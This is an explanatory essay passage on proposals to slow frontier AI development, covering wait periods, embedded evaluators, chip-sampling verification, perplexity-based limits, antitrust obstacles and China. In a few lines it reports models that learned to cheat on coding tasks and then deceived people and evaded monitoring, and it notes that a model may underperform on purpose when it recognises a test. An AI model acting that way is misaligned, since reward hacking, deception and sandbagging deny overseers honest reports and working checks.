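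That wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It delays research by less than 14 days because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 20 per cent faster (an invented figure), waiting 14 days would set them back about two days, and waiting 60 to 90 days would set them back 10 to 15. The main benefit of waiting is time to examine a model before researchers use it to help build its successor.

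A conditional commitment would work well for extending the wait from 14 days to 60. Anthropic could keep the 14-day wait whatever others do, and promise to extend it to 60 days once OpenAI and Google DeepMind sign the same promise. If they refused, Anthropic would lose nothing, and everyone would learn who had refused.

### Which promises bind, and which limit speed

| Commitment or proposal | Does it depend on rivals? | Is it binding? | Does it limit speed? |
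|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Yes, on a careful rival being close to AGI | No | It would, if triggered |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No | No | Only if a company judges its own risks intolerable |
| OpenAI's safeguards clause, 2025 | Yes, on a rival lacking safeguards | Partly, through California law | No, it allows weaker safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Yes, on Anthropic being ahead | Partly, through California law | It might, if Anthropic judges the risk significant |
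| Employees' statement, July | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's pauses, August to October | No | No, and both are over | They did, for about two weeks each |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | No | No |
| White House accord, September | No | No | No |
| US–China hotline, September | No | It has no known penalty | No |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November | No | No | Yes, a little |
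| OpenAI's common limits, November | Yes, developers would adopt them together | Not yet adopted | It would |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | No, it would cover every American developer | It would be, if Congress passed it | It would |

The California law in the table is SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But a developer can easily drop a commitment, because the law lets it rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A $1 million fine would also be a negligible expense for a company that had just raised $81 billion.

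All the measures that have slowed any AI developer so far are small steps that individual companies took on their own. Proposals that could slow the whole field have yet to be put into practice, and each party will need a way to check whether the others comply.

### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company much as its own staff do, with offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News. Amodei wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Access to training is important for checking a speed limit, because a company can break the limit months before it releases anything.

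Anthropic gave this kind of access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This would have been hard to work out from Anthropic's public releases alone.

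In an agreement between companies, evaluators could tell the other members whether a company had stayed within the limit without revealing how its models work. An evaluator working in the company's offices might also notice a forbidden training run within days.

Evaluators can still miss a project that managers hide from them, such as a run in a rented data centre under another name. Employees are some protection, since a large training run needs many people and SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers. Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the industry for their pay or their next job is harder to answer. A common fund that all the companies pay into, but none of them controls, would help with the pay. A rule against working for a company for a few years after evaluating it would help with the next job, though fewer good people would then apply. At present a company can also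 end the arrangement, because nothing obliges it to let evaluators stay.

### Watching chips and data centres

Governments are unlikely to let a rival country's evaluators work inside their AI companies, at least at first, so they would need to check something they can observe from further away, most obviously computing hardware. A large training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Satellites can spot the buildings, the cooling equipment and the power lines.

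But satellites can't show what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The owner would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from a random sample of chips matched those records. Governments would track new chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

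Random sampling is surprisingly effective. Suppose a secret run uses 2 per cent of a country's registered chips and inspectors examine *n* of them. Their chance of finding at least one that took part is

1 − 0.98^*n*

Inspectors who sample twelve chips have a 21 per cent chance of detecting cheating, which is about the chance needed to deter it in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Sampling a hundred chips raises the chance to 87 per cent. But these figures apply only to registered chips. If a country also had smuggled chips, or made its own without declaring them, it could train the model on those, and inspectors who sampled only the registered chips would not detect it.

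American export controls limit how much computing capacity China has, but they also make compliance harder to check, because they give Chinese companies a reason to smuggle chips and to build factories that no foreigner monitors. The United States could offer to sell China some chips if inspectors were allowed to check a sample of them, but Amodei opposes loosening the controls, and the extra chips would shorten the American lead.

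Chip monitoring also works better for some kinds of training than for others. Pretraining keeps many closely connected chips busy for weeks, which is fairly distinctive. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from serving customers, because in both cases chips spend much of their time producing answers. Developers also keep finding ways to train better models with the same hardware, so a fixed limit on computing allows more capable models every year.

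### Pachocki's case for perplexity

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that Amodei's September call to slow down left open how to measure the pace. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity.

During pretraining, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. *Perplexity* measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen before. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If it gives the correct token a probability of a quarter, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. For *N* tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each correct one, this is

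−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*

A perplexity of 2 is therefore a loss of about 0.69, and lower scores are better.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques for building AI products mostly use intelligence that comes from one simple process, prediction, so progress at prediction is a guide to progress in general. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within them until they understand their models' behaviour better and have better tools for monitoring it. OpenAI published its scores to begin this effort, although doing so gave competitors a clearer view of its position. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc.

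Perplexity has advantages as the basis for a limit. As a single number, it leaves less room for argument than "stop before it becomes dangerous". Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many tests of capability have become obsolete. A company can also calculate it before the later stages of training, so a limit could stop a model before anyone gave it dangerous skills.

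The published scores also show that progress has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose negotiators set a limit 0.05 below today's best score. A developer would have taken a little over two years to reach it at the old rate, but would take less than four months at the new one. A year-long negotiation could therefore produce a limit that several companies had already passed.

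*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that comparing models from different companies is harder than comparing models from the same company. Companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25, though neither model is better. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead solves this particular problem, since both models then score 0.25.

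The choice of text could matter too. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. But Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight models on code, web pages and other text, and the choice made little difference to the main result. A neutral body could keep a collection of new text secret and have embedded evaluators run every company's models on it.

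### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and welcoming the idea of shared measures. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

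Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of capability. The Chinese technology writer 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, reports the figures for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that forbade any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern, rising from 130 to 140 between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with almost no change in loss. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's graph, in which loss hardly differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

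A limit on loss could also encourage the kind of training that most worries safety researchers. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting a high score whether or not it does what people meant. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. They might then leap ahead as soon as the limit loosened.

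Companies might also cheat on the measure itself. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An evaluator would notice that trick immediately, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from ordinary differences in training.

A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A cap would therefore cut the speed of progress by about half, with a plausible range from a quarter to two-thirds. This estimate is probably too high, because companies under a real cap would work much harder on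 everything it didn't restrict. The result also may not apply to the leading closed models.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki asked for perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to add measurements such as overall capability after training and how readily a model evades monitoring. In the example, a rule that forbade either a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 145 would have stopped both GPT-4.5 and o3. A company can lower a capability score by leaving a model's best skills out of the tested version, and a model that recognises a test may perform worse on purpose. But a company would find it harder to cheat on both measures than on one.

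### Competition law

An agreement between rivals to slow down may be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar ban. Safety is a weak defense in American courts. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

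An earlier case shows why the law is strict. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. If the accusation was true, they saved money by slowing down together while the public breathed dirtier air. OpenAI acknowledges that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. A private agreement to slow down AI development could lose all of these benefits while bringing little safety.

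Altman and Amodei put different weight on this obstacle. Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption before it works on safety, while Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Both can be right. Each company can admit evaluators, publish its scores or delay its own model without agreeing anything with a competitor. Promises that depend on a competitor's restraint work best in a prisoner's dilemma, but they also raise the most legal difficulty, because a promise such as "we will wait 60 days if you do" looks very much like an agreement to restrict output.

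Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that developers could adopt individually. This would be safer legally, but each company would be free to drop its limit. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, since it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also impose the limit itself. Companies are free to lobby for such a law together, so competition law is a reason for them to involve the government rather than do nothing.

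### Sacks, self-interest and China

David Sacks challenged the companies to slow down on their own. He wrote that if they ignored the challenge, it would show that their calls for a slower pace were either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic's six-week delay is a partial answer. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, which suggests that investors may tolerate more caution than executives fear. But one day's price can have many causes, and investors might react differently to a delay of a year.

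Sacks's test is fair to a company that says it cannot slow down at all. It is much less fair to one that wants everyone to slow down a lot, because it could be sincere and still lose by slowing down first. A better test of sincerity is to offer the company a binding promise that takes effect only when its main rivals sign too.

AI companies that call for rules or a slowdown may still be acting out of self-interest. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it doesn't choose. A general slowdown can also protect whoever is ahead. But different rules favour different companies. A fixed cap on capability restrains the leader first and lets followers catch up, so a leader has little selfish reason to want one. Rich companies can afford expensive audits more easily than start-ups can, and restrictions on chips or on copying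 models' outputs mostly hurt followers. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by applying the audits only to companies training models near the frontier. They can also ask a company that lobbies for a rule what the rule would have stopped it from doing in the past year.

Chinese developers are outside nearly all of the 2026 commitments, and the hotline is the only one that includes their government. This limits how long American companies can slow down together without losing their lead, but it hardly affects the measures they have adopted so far. A six-week delay is about half the shortest measured gap, which is about three months. For longer slowdowns, American companies could agree to 60-day waits for as long as the best Chinese models stayed at least three months behind on tests run by a neutral body. As in the 1936 naval treaty, they would be free to speed up if an outsider came too close.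 The tests would need to be well protected from manipulation, because any member that wanted to leave would gain by exaggerating how close China was.

An agreement with China would probably have to begin with something smaller than a limit on the speed of AI development. Amodei thinks the easiest step would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a limit on self-improving AI harder still. Amodei compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other. Satellites could count many of those missiles, but they can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Until inspectors can tell the difference, each government would largely have to trust the other to comply.
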